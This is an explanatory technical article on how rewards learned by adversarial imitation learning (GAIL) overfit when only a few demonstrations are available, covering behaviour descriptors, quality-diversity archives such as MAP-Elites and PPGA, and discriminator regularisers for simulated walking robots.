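# Overfitting of learned reward functions in imitation from a few demonstrations, and regularisation by behaviour descriptors

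## How is a reward learned from demonstrations, and what is a behaviour descriptor?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a skill from recordings of an expert. Reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function, which scores each moment of behaviour, and searches by trial and error for behaviour with a high total score. Somebody has to write the reward function, but for a skill such as walking, showing good examples is often easier than writing a formula.

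Adversarial imitation learning combines the two approaches. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's, turns the classifier's output into a reward, and passes this reward to an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm. Because the reward is learned from data, it can overfit like any other model. With only a few recordings, it may fit them closely and give poor guidance everywhere else. In 2024 and 2025, one research group, working mostly with simulated walking robots, proposed to remedy this by giving the reward model a behaviour descriptor. This is a short numerical summary of how the robot moves, for instance which of its feet touch the ground.

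### States, actions and the pairs a policy visits

Researchers usually model these problems as a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves through states, takes actions and receives feedback (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025, *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*). A state s describes the situation at one moment. For Humanoid, a simulated two-legged figure that recurs in the experiments, the state is a list of 227 numbers. An action a is what the agent does next, which for Humanoid is a list of 17 numbers that drive the joints. A policy π maps each state to an action or, more generally, to a probability for every possible action, written π(a|s).

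After each action the simulator produces a new state and a reward. An episode is one run from start to finish, at most 1,000 steps in these tasks, and the return is the sum of its rewards. During training, algorithms usually discount later rewards by multiplying them by a factor γ, a little below 1, for each step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

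Simulators for walking tasks come with a reward, called the true reward, that increases with forward progress and stability and decreases with energy use. An imitation learner's objective does not include this reward. The learner instead uses demonstrations, each a recorded episode of the expert's states and actions. Researchers use the true reward afterwards to measure how well the imitation worked.

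The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning: treat each recorded state as a question and the expert's action as the right answer, and fit a policy by supervised learning. Small mistakes then carry the learner into states that the recordings do not contain, where it makes larger ones. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoided this by comparing whole patterns of behaviour. Their central object is the occupancy measure,

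ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) · Σ_t γ^t P(s_t = s | π),

where the sum runs over time steps and P(s_t = s | π) is the probability that policy π is in state s at step t. Up to a constant factor, ρ_π is the distribution of state-action pairs that an agent meets when it follows π, with early steps weighted more heavily. Each valid occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy. A learner whose pairs have the same distribution as the expert's therefore acts as the expert does, and the problem of imitation becomes a problem of matching two distributions.

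### One round of GAIL

Ho and Ermon's algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), does the matching with two neural networks, a policy and a discriminator. The discriminator D(s, a) takes a state-action pair and returns a number between 0 and 1. In what follows, an output near 1 means "expert" and an output near 0 means "learner".

At the start of each round, the current policy runs in the simulator for one or more episodes and produces a new batch of state-action pairs. Every round uses the same demonstrations, since the expert provides no new ones.

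The next step is to train the discriminator on both sets, labelling expert pairs 1 and learner pairs 0. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which is −log D(s, a) for an expert pair and −log(1 − D(s, a)) for a learner pair. On a learner pair, an output of 0.9 gives a loss of 2.30, while an output of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.11. To reduce the loss, gradient descent lowers the discriminator's outputs on learner pairs and raises them on expert pairs.

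The discriminator's output then gives the learned reward,

r(s, a) = −log(1 − D(s, a)),

which is close to zero where the pair looks like the learner's and grows without limit as D approaches 1. Finally a reinforcement-learning algorithm improves the policy on this reward. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation, which limits how far the policy may change in one update. Later work mostly uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a simpler method with the same aim. With the new policy the next round can start.

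The labels often cause confusion. In their own paper, Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, with outputs near 1 for the learner, and their policy minimises log D. Swapping the labels replaces D with 1 − D, so the policy minimises log(1 − D), which is the same as maximising the reward above. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, notes that most modern implementations treat the expert as class 1.

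Santana illustrates a round with made-up scores. The learner's behaviour scores 0.3 at first, a policy update raises the score to 0.7, and retraining the discriminator lowers it to 0.5. If these were outputs for a single state-action pair, the learned reward would go from 0.36 to 1.20 and then to 0.69. The reward falls in the last step because the discriminator changed, while the learner's behaviour stayed the same. The learned reward keeps changing in this way for as long as training continues.

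A little algebra shows what the target is. If the discriminator had unlimited data and capacity, and saw as many expert pairs as learner pairs, its best output would be

D*(s, a) = ρ_E(s, a) / (ρ_E(s, a) + ρ_π(s, a)),

with ρ_E for the expert's occupancy measure, and the reward would become log(1 + ρ_E/ρ_π). The reward is high for pairs that the expert visits more often than the learner does, and low for pairs that the learner visits too often. When the two distributions agree, the output is 0.5 everywhere, the reward is log 2 everywhere, and the policy has no reason to move. Ho and Ermon proved the corresponding result for the whole objective. The loss of the best possible discriminator measures, up to a constant, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a standard distance between distributions that is zero only when they are equal.

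All of this assumes that ρ_E is known. In practice, it is estimated from a few episodes, and the learned reward can overfit to them.

GAIL still did well in its first tests, which Ho and Ermon ran on nine simulated control tasks with varying numbers of demonstrations, each about 50 state-action pairs long. On the harder physics-based tasks, it nearly always reached at least 70 per cent of the expert's performance. On Humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size tested, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60 per cent of the expert's performance. GAIL reduced the amount of expert data needed, but it took about as much practice in the simulator as reinforcement learning had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

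### Why one good policy may not be enough

When GAIL succeeds, it produces one policy, which mixes several behaviours if the demonstrations do. That policy is enough for a robot that will always work under the same conditions as the demonstrations.

A controller that knows only one gait may fail when conditions change, though. Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Diversifying Policy Behaviors with Extrinsic Behavioral Curiosity*, give the example of a robot with a damaged leg, which can switch to hopping on the sound leg if its controller has a stock of different gaits. They simulated such changes by weakening the motor in Humanoid's left knee and by changing the ground friction under Walker2d, a simpler two-legged figure. Without any retraining, they ran every stored policy under the new conditions and picked the one that did best. This is easy in a simulator but would be much harder on a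 physical robot.

Recording a large collection of gaits is hard, and an expert may be able to supply only a few episodes. Wan and colleagues used four per task. The aim is then to learn hundreds or thousands of distinct, competent policies from four recordings, though most of these policies will produce ways of moving that no recording shows. This requires a criterion for when two policies count as different.

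### The descriptor

Comparing network weights does not help, since two networks with very different weights can walk identically. A behaviour descriptor compares what the policies do. For walking robots the standard choice is foot contact. Let δ_i(s) be 1 if foot i touches the ground in state s and 0 if it does not. For a two-legged walker, δ(s) = (δ_1(s), δ_2(s)) is the single-step descriptor, and it has four possible values: both feet down, left only, right only, or neither. The episode descriptor is its average over the T steps of an episode,

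m_i = (1/T) · Σ_t δ_i(s_t),

so that m = (m_1, m_2) holds the share of time each foot spends on the ground. Batra, Fontaine and colleagues (2023), in *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning*, show a Humanoid policy that travels fast by jumping, with its left foot down 30 per cent of the time and its right foot 22 per cent. Its descriptor is m = (0.30, 0.22). A figure that stands still on both feet has m = (1, 1).

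Averaging loses information. A walker that strictly alternates its feet has m = (0.5, 0.5), and so does one that hops with both feet together and spends half its time in the air. The single-step descriptor distinguishes them, because the alternating walker produces only (1, 0) and (0, 1), while the hopper produces (1, 1) and (0, 0).

The episode descriptor can be computed only once the episode is over, which makes it awkward for reinforcement learning, where each reward should depend on the current state and action. Batra and colleagues therefore used δ_i(s) as a stand-in for m_i and called the stand-in a Markovian measure proxy ("measure" is the field's usual word for a descriptor). An algorithm rewarded with δ_1(s) learns to keep the left foot down more of the time, which raises m_1.

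Foot contact is one of many possible descriptors. Wan and colleagues also tested the height of the lowest foot, which is a single number, and the direction the torso faces, given as a cosine and a sine. For Ant, a four-legged robot, foot contact needs four numbers. A person has to choose the descriptor in advance, and this choice determines which differences between policies count.

### Archive, coverage and QD-Score

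A descriptor gives each policy a position in descriptor space. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) builds on this idea with an algorithm called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a performance measure and a few features of interest, which form the descriptor, and divides the feature space into a grid of cells. The algorithm places some random solutions in the grid, then repeatedly picks a stored solution, alters it at random, and evaluates the result. The new solution goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or if it performs better than the current occupant, which it replaces. The outcome is an archive of the best policy found for each cell.

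Some cells may stay empty. Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons, and an empty cell alone isn't enough to tell which applies. Either no solution with those features can exist, as when physics rules out a robot of a certain height and weight, or one exists and the search has missed it.

Research on such archives is called quality diversity, and it uses two summary measures. Coverage is the share of cells that hold a policy. QD-Score is the sum of the returns of the policies in the filled cells. The imitation experiments always calculate QD-Score from the true return, not from the discriminator's reward.

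Wan and colleagues used a 50 by 50 grid for Humanoid, giving 2,500 cells, each two percentage points wide on each axis. A policy with m = (0.31, 0.23) falls in the cell covering 0.30 to 0.32 for the left foot and 0.22 to 0.24 for the right. When plain GAIL supplied the reward, their search filled 82.25 per cent of the grid, or about 2,056 cells, and the policies in those cells had an average true return of 924. Multiplying the number of filled cells by the average return gives 1.90 million, compared with the published QD-Score of 1.86 million. A small gap is expected because each published figure is an average over three runs.

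An average of 924 is low compared with the four demonstrations, which had returns between 7,806 and 9,723. When Wan and colleagues ran the same search on the true reward, it filled fewer cells (62 per cent) with much better policies (4,700 on average), for a QD-Score of 7.38 million. Coverage and QD-Score can therefore each mislead when read alone, and Batra and colleagues warn against both. An archive full of poor policies can beat a smaller archive of good ones on both measures.

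Coverage is the easier of the two to inflate, because even a policy that falls over after a few steps has a foot-contact average and is therefore assigned a cell. Batra and colleagues found that a variant of their own algorithm reached 100 per cent coverage on Humanoid without finding any high-performing policies. They attribute this to a step size that grew out of control, producing policies so erratic that they landed in distant cells by chance. To check for this kind of luck, they ran every archived policy another 50 times and rebuilt the archive from the averages.

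### How PPGA fills the archive

MAP-Elites alters policies at random, which scales poorly to neural networks with many thousands of weights. The main imitation experiments instead use Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence (PPGA), which Batra and colleagues designed for policies of this size. PPGA keeps one search policy, branches many others off it, and moves the search policy so that the branches reach new parts of the grid.

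1. Make three copies of the search policy and train each with PPO for ten iterations, the first on the reward, the second on δ_1(s) and the third on δ_2(s). Subtract the original weights from each trained copy. The three differences serve as gradient estimates: one direction in weight space leads to a higher return, one to more contact with the left foot, one to more contact with the right.
2. Draw three mixing coefficients c_0, c_1 and c_2 from a Gaussian distribution, add up the three directions in those proportions, and add the result to the search policy's weights. This gives one new policy. A negative c_1 gives a policy that keeps its left foot off the ground more. Batra and colleagues branched 300 policies per round in this way.
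3. Run each new policy in ten parallel copies of the environment, average its return and its descriptor, and insert it in the archive if it qualifies for its cell.
4. Rank the coefficient draws by how much their policies improved the archive, and shift the Gaussian towards the better ones. An evolution strategy called xNES does this. Filling an empty cell often improves the archive more than replacing a decent occupant, so the ranking leans towards unexplored regions.
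5. Take the mean coefficients of the shifted Gaussian, combine the reward and the two single-step descriptors in those proportions, and train the search policy on the mixture for ten more iterations of PPO. This moves it towards the part of the grid where the next branches should pay off most.
6. If the round changed nothing in the archive, reset the Gaussian and restart from a stored policy picked at random.

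The descriptor directions account for much of the coverage. When Batra and colleagues removed them and kept only the reward's direction, coverage on Humanoid fell from 98.67 to 32.06 per cent, while the best return barely changed (9,677 before, 9,653 after). That test used a grid of only 100 cells, and coverage figures from grids of different sizes are not comparable because finer grids are harder to fill.

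PPGA also loosens the rule for entering a cell. Each cell has a threshold, and a new policy has to beat that threshold instead of the return of the policy already there. When a policy with return f enters, the threshold t moves only part of the way towards f, to (1 − α)t + αf. On Humanoid, Batra and colleagues set α to 0.1. A first policy with a return of 1,000 would then raise the threshold from 0 to 100, and a later policy with a return of 600 would still count as an improvement. This keeps the search in a region for longer.

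Batra and colleagues gave PPGA the true reward. Wan and colleagues replaced it with a learned one, so the first direction in step 1 and the reward in step 5 come from the discriminator. At the end of each round, they retrained the discriminator on the demonstrations and on fresh samples from the search policy. They ran 2,000 rounds, which took about two days on one graphics processor.

No policy trains on the true reward, but step 3 still uses the true return to decide whether a policy enters the archive. Wan and colleagues explain that the learned reward keeps changing, so errors would build up in the archive if it were used for this decision. They report that performance dropped markedly when they tried it. In their pseudocode, the same archive improvements also produce the ranking in step 4, so the true reward indirectly influences where the search goes next. A robot with four recordings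 and no simulator reward could not use the true reward in either step.

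## Why does a reward learned from a few demonstrations overfit?

A reward learned from a few demonstrations can go wrong in two ways, which papers often treat as one. The first is memorisation, where the discriminator fits the recorded samples so closely that it gives a low output even for a new episode by the same expert. The second is a localised reward, which is high only near the demonstrated behaviour, however good other behaviours may be. More demonstrations of the same behaviour reduce memorisation but don't make the reward less localised.

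### Deriving the ideal discriminator

Both failures are easiest to see from where the ideal output, D* = ρ_E/(ρ_E + ρ_π), comes from. With equal numbers of expert and learner pairs, a given pair (s, a) contributes

−ρ_E(s, a) · log D(s, a) − ρ_π(s, a) · log(1 − D(s, a))

to the expected cross-entropy loss. A discriminator without restrictions can choose its output at each pair independently, so it is enough to minimise this expression one pair at a time. The derivative with respect to D is −ρ_E/D + ρ_π/(1 − D). It is zero when ρ_E · (1 − D) = ρ_π · D, and solving for D gives the formula. The second derivative is positive, so this is a minimum.

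The reward depends only on the ratio of the two distributions. A pair that is three times as common in the expert's behaviour as in the learner's has an output of 0.75 and a reward of log 4, or 1.39. If it is three times as common in the learner's behaviour instead, the output is 0.25 and the reward is 0.29.

### Memorisation

The algorithm replaces ρ_E with N recorded state-action pairs, each with weight 1/N. Four Humanoid episodes of 1,000 steps each give 4,000 points in a 244-dimensional space of states and actions. States and actions are real-valued, and the policy adds continuous random noise to its actions, so the learner has zero probability of exactly matching a recorded pair. D* is therefore 1 at the recorded pairs, where ρ_π contributes nothing, and 0 everywhere else, where the expert's weight is zero.

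The reward is then infinite on 4,000 isolated points and zero on every pair the learner produces. Reinforcement learning improves a policy by comparing the returns of the actions it has tried, so it can't learn to prefer a clean stride to a stumble if both earn zero. Even a perfect copy of the expert would earn zero, because its new samples would miss the recorded points. Under the true ρ_E, it would earn log 2 at every step.

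This problem is well known from generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators on which GAIL is modelled. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) proves that if two distributions lie in separate closed and bounded regions, there is a smooth discriminator that classifies every sample correctly and has zero slope on both regions. Two finite sets that share no points meet this condition. In the paper's experiments, a new discriminator trained against a frozen image generator quickly reached zero error, even when the generator had trained for 25 epochs and its images were remarkably good. According to *Non-parametric estimation of Jensen-Shannon Divergence in Generative Adversarial Network training* (2017), training on a finite-sample version of the objective inevitably produces a constant discriminator.

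A flat discriminator gives no training signal to a GAN's generator, which learns from the discriminator's slope, or to a GAIL policy, which needs only differences in reward between the behaviours it tries. In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) explain that in imitation, a perfect discriminator gives low outputs on everything the policy does, and the reward becomes zero or constant.

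Real discriminators stop short of this extreme for several reasons. A network of modest size cannot easily place 4,000 separate spikes in a 244-dimensional space. Its output changes gradually between neighbouring pairs, so pairs near the recorded ones also receive some reward, and it is this reward that guides the learner. Training also takes only a limited number of gradient steps per round, which leaves the network far from the minimum of its loss. Finally, the learner's behaviour keeps changing, so a boundary that separates the demonstrations from one batch of that behaviour may not separate them from the next.

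The last of these gives only partial protection. The learner's samples change from round to round, but the demonstrations do not, so what the network learns about individual recordings stays useful and can accumulate over thousands of rounds. *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) reports that without noise in the expert data, the discriminator could always tell expert from learner, and that adding noise helped training converge, especially with few expert examples. Noise spreads each recorded point over a small region that the learner's samples can fall within. Gradient penalties and information bottlenecks also restrict the discriminator.

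These restrictions are also why more demonstrations help. An unrestricted discriminator could fit each recorded point separately, whether there were four thousand or four million. A restricted network has to give similar outputs to similar pairs, so the denser the recordings are, the harder it is to fit them without also fitting the expert's behaviour in general.

### Two gaits, one of them demonstrated

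Suppose a two-legged robot can hop forward on its left leg or its right. The two gaits are mirror images with the same speed and energy use, so their true returns are equal. The expert always hops on the left leg, and its demonstrations are unlimited, which rules out memorisation. Suppose also that the gaits share no state-action pairs. This is nearly true, since the joint angles differ except around the starting pose.

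Suppose the learner hops on its left leg for a fraction q of the time and on its right leg for the rest. On left-leg pairs, ρ_π is q times ρ_E, so the ideal output is 1/(1 + q) and the reward is log(1 + 1/q). On right-leg pairs, ρ_E is zero, so the output and the reward are zero.

| Learner's time on the left leg | Ideal output, left | Reward per step, left | Reward per step, right |
|---|---|---|---|
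| 10% | 0.91 | 2.40 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.67 | 1.10 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0 |

If a learner divides its time evenly between the two legs, 1,000 steps on the left leg earn a total reward of about 1,100, and 1,000 steps on the right leg earn nothing. The number of demonstrations does not appear in either formula. A thousand more recordings of left-leg hopping would make the estimate of ρ_E more accurate but leave the right-leg reward at zero.

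Statisticians would hesitate to call this overfitting, which normally means a gap between the sample and the population it came from, because here the discriminator represents the population exactly. The result is also correct as imitation, since the objective is to match the expert, and the expert never hops on its right leg. The reward fails only if the aim is a collection of different gaits, each as good as possible.

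The recordings also contain no evidence about the gait the expert did not demonstrate. An expert that hops on its left leg out of habit produces the same data as one whose right leg would collapse under it, so no statistical method can determine from the data alone whether hopping on the right leg is good. That information has to come from demonstrations of other gaits or from an assumption, for example that what makes hopping good on one leg also makes it good on the other.

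The variety of the demonstrations therefore matters separately from their number. *Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) observes that adversarial losses make imitation depend heavily on the coverage and quality of the expert's samples, and that efforts to use fewer samples make the problem worse. The paper offers this as a general remark and does not measure it.

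### Spurious features

A discriminator can also separate expert from learner by features unrelated to the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues studied this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019), using simulated robot arms that learned from camera images. For each task, people steered the arm by hand to record 100 demonstrations. The discriminator received single frames without the expert's actions. The imitation methods did not use the true reward, which was 1 for every step on which the task was solved, up to 200 per episode.

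A strengthened version of GAIL achieved a reward of about 165 on the basic task, in which the arm had to lift a red block. When the researchers added a blue and a green block that played no part in the task, the reward dropped to about 30. They found that the discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorising the initial block positions in all 100 demonstrations. To check this, they started the learner's training episodes from block positions in the demonstrations, so the discriminator could no longer use those positions to identify the expert. Performance improved greatly.

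In such a case, the number of frames is a misleading measure of how varied the data are. If the extra blocks stay where they are, each episode shows only one arrangement of them, however long it lasts. The number of arrangements therefore equals the number of demonstrations, whether that is four or a hundred.

The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, the discriminator can tell a clumsy arm from a skilled one by its behaviour. Once the learner moves competently, behaviour no longer separates the two sets of frames, and the discriminator can lower its loss further only by using irrelevant differences. Żołna and colleagues simulated the end point of this process with a fixed reward of 1 for every expert frame and 0 for every learner frame. Learners trained on this reward reached about half the reward of the researchers' own method on the basic task, and less than 5 out of 200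 with the extra blocks. They probably learned something on the basic task because the training setup mixed demonstrations into the policy's training data, so the expert frames still carried a useful signal. The original GAIL trains its policy only on the policy's own samples, so it lacks this signal.

Their remedy, called TRAIL, needs examples on which the discriminator should be unable to tell the expert from the learner. The first ten frames of an episode show almost no task behaviour, so anything that separates the expert's early frames from the learner's must be irrelevant to the task. During training, the algorithm checks the discriminator's accuracy on a balanced batch of these frames. If the accuracy is one half or more, it reverses the sign of the loss on them, which pushes the network to unlearn whatever it was using to tell them apart.

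TRAIL also ends a learner's episode early if the discriminator's output stays above the median for that episode for ten steps in a row, so few of the samples labelled "learner" show successful behaviour. The strengthened GAIL used this early stopping too, so the early frames account for the difference between the two methods. A follow-up by Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, examined the labelling problem. The discriminator learns to give low outputs even to successful learner episodes, which significantly hindered imitation in their experiments.

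With the extra blocks present, TRAIL earned about 180, against about 30 for the strengthened GAIL. Both methods trained on images with random changes in brightness, cropping and rotation. Without these changes, TRAIL's reward fell to about 10, so the early-frame constraint was not enough by itself. These figures are approximate best rewards from the first 12 hours of training.

More data would not remove every spurious feature. In another test, the gripper in the demonstrations had a different colour from the learner's, a difference that is present in every frame however many demonstrations are collected. TRAIL still solved the task, while the strengthened GAIL got worse. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) describes how such a signal can lead the policy to settle in a part of the state space that does not correspond to any meaningful behaviour.

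When a walking robot's state is a list of joint angles and velocities, it contains no visual details such as coloured blocks. The expert's and learner's data can still differ systematically, for example when the demonstrations come from human motion capture and the learner is a simulated figure. In the descriptor experiments, the expert and the learner have the same body and simulator, which removes the most obvious source of such differences.

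### How much do discriminators memorise?

Researchers can test directly for memorisation by comparing the discriminator's outputs on the expert episodes used in training with its outputs on held-out ones. For the task with extra blocks, the TRAIL researchers collected 25 additional demonstrations for this purpose. With the strengthened GAIL, outputs approached 1 on the training demonstrations but fell below 0.5 on the new ones, so the discriminator misclassified new expert episodes as the learner's. With TRAIL, outputs on the two sets stayed close together throughout training.

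Tucker, Gleave and Russell (2018), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games*, ran a similar test on the simple game Catcher and the racing game Enduro, using a method related to GAIL and eight demonstrations per game. They measured the share of fresh expert samples that the discriminator misclassified as the learner's, and took anything above 50 per cent as a sign of overfitting. Giving the discriminator more samples per training step, up to about 16,000 frames instead of 1,024, greatly reduced this share in both games but did not eliminate overfitting. The extra samples came from the same eight demonstrations and from earlier versions of the policy, so the experiment did not vary the amount of expert data.

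They also replaced the discriminator's raw image input with a short numerical code, which a separate network had learned from random play. On Enduro, the code reduced overfitting more than the larger dataset did. With 1,024 frames, the discriminator using the code misclassified fewer fresh expert samples than the one using raw images did with about 16,000. But the larger dataset had more effect on how well the policies played. So a discriminator that generalises better to fresh expert samples does not necessarily produce a better policy.

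In *DiffAIL*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured GAIL in much the same way on simulated walking and running. They trained the discriminator on four demonstrations and tested it on 36 others from the same expert (36,000 pairs), counting an output of at least 0.5 as correct. In separate runs with a single demonstration, they recorded GAIL's best true return during training. Hopper is a one-legged figure, and HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner that moves in a vertical plane.

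| Task | Fresh expert pairs recognised (4 demonstrations) | Best return as a share of the expert's (1 demonstration) |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 83.3% | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 83.8% | 98% |
| Walker2d | 90.5% | 29% |
| Ant | 81.7% | 107% |

A discriminator that had only memorised its training pairs would recognise none of the fresh pairs, so the network was far from that extreme. Wang and colleagues' own method, which uses a diffusion model as the discriminator, recognised between 92.8 and 98.8 per cent, so GAIL had room for improvement. They point out that all 40 demonstrations for a task came from one trained policy and may be very similar, which makes the test easier.

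The percentages are hard to interpret by themselves, because a discriminator that labels everything "expert" would score 100. Testing on the four training demonstrations as well would show how much of the error comes from memorisation, but the published test covers only the fresh ones. The ideal score is also unclear. When learner and expert match, the ideal output is 0.5 everywhere, and a real network whose output varies around 0.5 would recognise about half of the fresh pairs. Tucker and his colleagues therefore aimed for 50 per cent, whereas Wang and colleagues treat a higher figure as better. By the standard of the video-game test, none of the four GAIL discriminators overfits.

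GAIL's returns were worst on Walker2d, the task on which its discriminator recognised the most fresh pairs. This is only suggestive, because the two columns come from runs with different numbers of demonstrations, but it agrees with the result on Enduro. On the other three tasks, a single demonstration was enough to train a policy close to or above the expert's level, which would be impossible with a flat reward.

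Wang and colleagues also compared the learner's total learned reward with its true return. For GAIL, the correlation was above 0.9 on two of the four tasks, 0.54 on another and −0.89 on the remaining one. On that last task, the learned reward tended to fall as the policy improved. A real discriminator becomes sharper during training, and this alone can lower the reward of an improving policy. With an ideal discriminator, the decline would be surprising, because the learner's average reward per step is at most log 2 and reaches this value when the learner matches the expert. The negative correlation shows that the learned reward was a poor guide to progress on this task, but it does not show that memorisation was the cause.

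These tests suggest severe memorisation for images with irrelevant objects in them and milder memorisation for robots with numerical states. They cannot detect a localised reward, because the fresh episodes come from the same expert as the recorded ones. In the hopping example, the discriminator would do well on new recordings of the left leg. Detecting a localised reward would require episodes that are equally good by the true reward but use a gait the expert never showed.

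### What the descriptor papers mean by overfitting

Wan, Bossens and colleagues, who proposed behaviour descriptors as a remedy, have used several terms for the problem. *Quality Diversity Imitation Learning* (2024) uses "localized reward" for a reward that treats only a single behaviour as high-performing, and attributes it to the assumption of a single expert in traditional methods. The paper later explains that GAIL overfits specific behaviours when demonstrations are few and that its discriminator struggles to generalise to unseen states, which results in localised and sparse rewards. The definition would still apply with unlimited data, as in the hopping example, but the later explanation mostly concerns a shortage of data.

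*Imitation from Diverse Behaviors* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the term "behavior-overfitted reward" for a reward that concentrates on the expert's specific behaviours and neglects all others. Because reinforcement learning converges on whatever earns a high reward, the policy stays near the demonstrated gaits. The paper emphasises the limited variety of the demonstrations, so its explanation concerns localised rewards rather than memorisation.

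In their 2025 paper on extrinsic behavioural curiosity, Wan, Yu and colleagues apply the idea of behaviour overfitting to policy optimisation itself. A policy can settle on one successful gait even when the reward is perfect. A reward model that generalised better would not solve this problem, but encouraging the policy to try new behaviours might.

The demonstrations in these experiments could cause both failures of the reward. For the 2024 paper, Wan and colleagues took the 500 best policies from an archive that PPGA had built with the true reward, and picked four episodes from them that were as different as possible. Using four different gaits makes the reward less localised, but it leaves only one episode per gait, which the discriminator can memorise more easily.

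With plain GAIL as the reward, the best Humanoid policy in their archive had a true return of 6,278, far above the archive's average of 924. A completely memorised reward could hardly have produced that policy, even though the true return helped to steer the search. We would expect a low average from a reward that gives little guidance away from the four demonstrated gaits, but partial memorisation could also produce one, and the returns alone are not enough to distinguish the two explanations.

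## How far do general regularisers of the discriminator help?

Researchers had ways to keep a discriminator from fitting its training samples too closely long before anyone gave it a behaviour descriptor. These regularisers use no knowledge of the task. Some limit how fast the output can change between neighbouring pairs, or how much information about a pair reaches the classifier. Others change the loss or replace the classifier with a different kind of model.

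### Limits on how sharply the output can change

Memorisation requires the output to jump between a recorded pair and its neighbours, and the gradient penalty makes such jumps costly. It picks a random point x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)x̃ on the line between an expert pair x and a learner pair x̃, and adds

λ · (‖∇D(x̂)‖ − k)²

to the discriminator's loss. Here ‖∇D(x̂)‖ is the slope of the discriminator at that point, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and k is a target slope, usually 0 or 1. Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, compared seven regularisers and applied this one to the logit, log(D/(1 − D)), instead of to D itself.

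Suppose the slope of the discriminator's logit never exceeds 1 and the discriminator outputs 0.9 for a recorded pair. A learner pair half a unit away then has an output of at least 0.845 and a reward of at least 1.86, compared with 2.30 for the recorded pair. An unrestricted discriminator could give that learner pair no reward.

The penalty discourages steep slopes only at the sampled points. Spectral normalisation enforces a limit on the slope everywhere by dividing each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector.

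Mixup trains the discriminator only on blends of expert and learner pairs, and blends the labels in the same proportion. The loss at x̂ is

−ε · log D(x̂) − (1 − ε) · log(1 − D(x̂)),

with ε drawn from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform when α = 1. A blend that is 70 per cent expert pulls the output towards 0.7. Isolated spikes at the recorded pairs therefore give a high loss, because a low one requires a gradual rise along the whole line.

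### Doubt about the learner's label

GAIL labels even successful learner pairs "learner". Positive-unlabelled GAIL (PUGAIL) assumes instead that a share η of the learner's pairs are expert-like. Its loss is

η · E_E[−log D] + max(−β, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η · E_E[−log(1 − D)]),

where E_E and E_π are averages over expert and learner samples. The subtraction removes what the expert-like pairs would add to the learner's side of the loss, and β limits how far the result can fall below zero.

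Without that limit, the derivation used for GAIL gives an ideal discriminator output of ηρ_E/ρ_π wherever ρ_π is at least ηρ_E. This output equals η when the learner matches the expert, so with η = 0.7 a perfect imitator receives a reward of 1.20 per step, compared with 0.69 under GAIL.

This corrects a labelling error but does not protect against memorisation. At a recorded pair that the learner never visits, the loss keeps falling as D approaches 1, and it falls without bound if β is infinite.

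### A budget of information

Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, put a noisy channel in front of the classifier. An encoder turns each input x into a Gaussian distribution over codes z, and the discriminator sees only a sample from it. Training minimises the usual cross-entropy subject to

E_x[KL(E(z|x) ‖ r(z))] ≤ I_c,

where E(z|x) is the encoder's distribution and r(z) is a standard Gaussian that doesn't depend on x. The Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the code for x departs from that default. Its average, over equal numbers of expert and learner samples, is an upper bound on the information that the codes carry about the inputs.

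Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes one bit of information per sample, so a discriminator limited to less than one bit cannot separate them perfectly. With half a bit, it mislabels at least 11 per cent of its samples, however large the network is. This bound applies to the noisy codes, but the policy's reward comes from the mean code, without the noise, and can separate the classes somewhat more sharply.

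Adding fixed noise to the inputs is a simpler way to blur the boundary, but it has little effect when the two sets of samples are far apart. The bottleneck adjusts the amount of noise automatically, because a multiplier on the constraint rises when the codes carry more information than the limit allows and falls when they carry less. The imitation version, VAIL, learned acrobatic skills from motion capture and running from raw video. Peng and colleagues report that it did far better on video than earlier adversarial methods.

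### A denoiser as the discriminator

The diffusion model in DiffAIL, the method of Wang and colleagues, is a network that learns to remove noise from data. DiffAIL adds noise to a state-action pair at several strengths, measures how badly the network predicts that noise, and averages the error into a loss L(s, a). The discriminator's output is then

D(s, a) = exp(−L(s, a)).

An error of 0.1 gives an output of 0.90, and an error of 2 gives 0.14. Adversarial training lowers the error on expert pairs and raises it on learner pairs. The hope is that a network must model how states and actions are related to restore an expert's pair, whereas a classifier can use any feature that happens to separate the samples. In the tests on fresh episodes, this discriminator recognised more expert pairs than GAIL's.

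### Wasserstein critics

GAIL's underlying distance between distributions has a weakness with finite samples. If the learner's pairs and the recorded pairs never coincide, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is at its maximum, whether they are a hair's breadth apart or miles. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance over which one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other, so it shrinks steadily as the learner gets closer. It can be written as

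W = max_f (E_E[f] − E_π[f]),

where the maximum runs over functions f whose slope never exceeds 1. A network called a critic plays the part of f, usually with a gradient penalty to keep its slope down.

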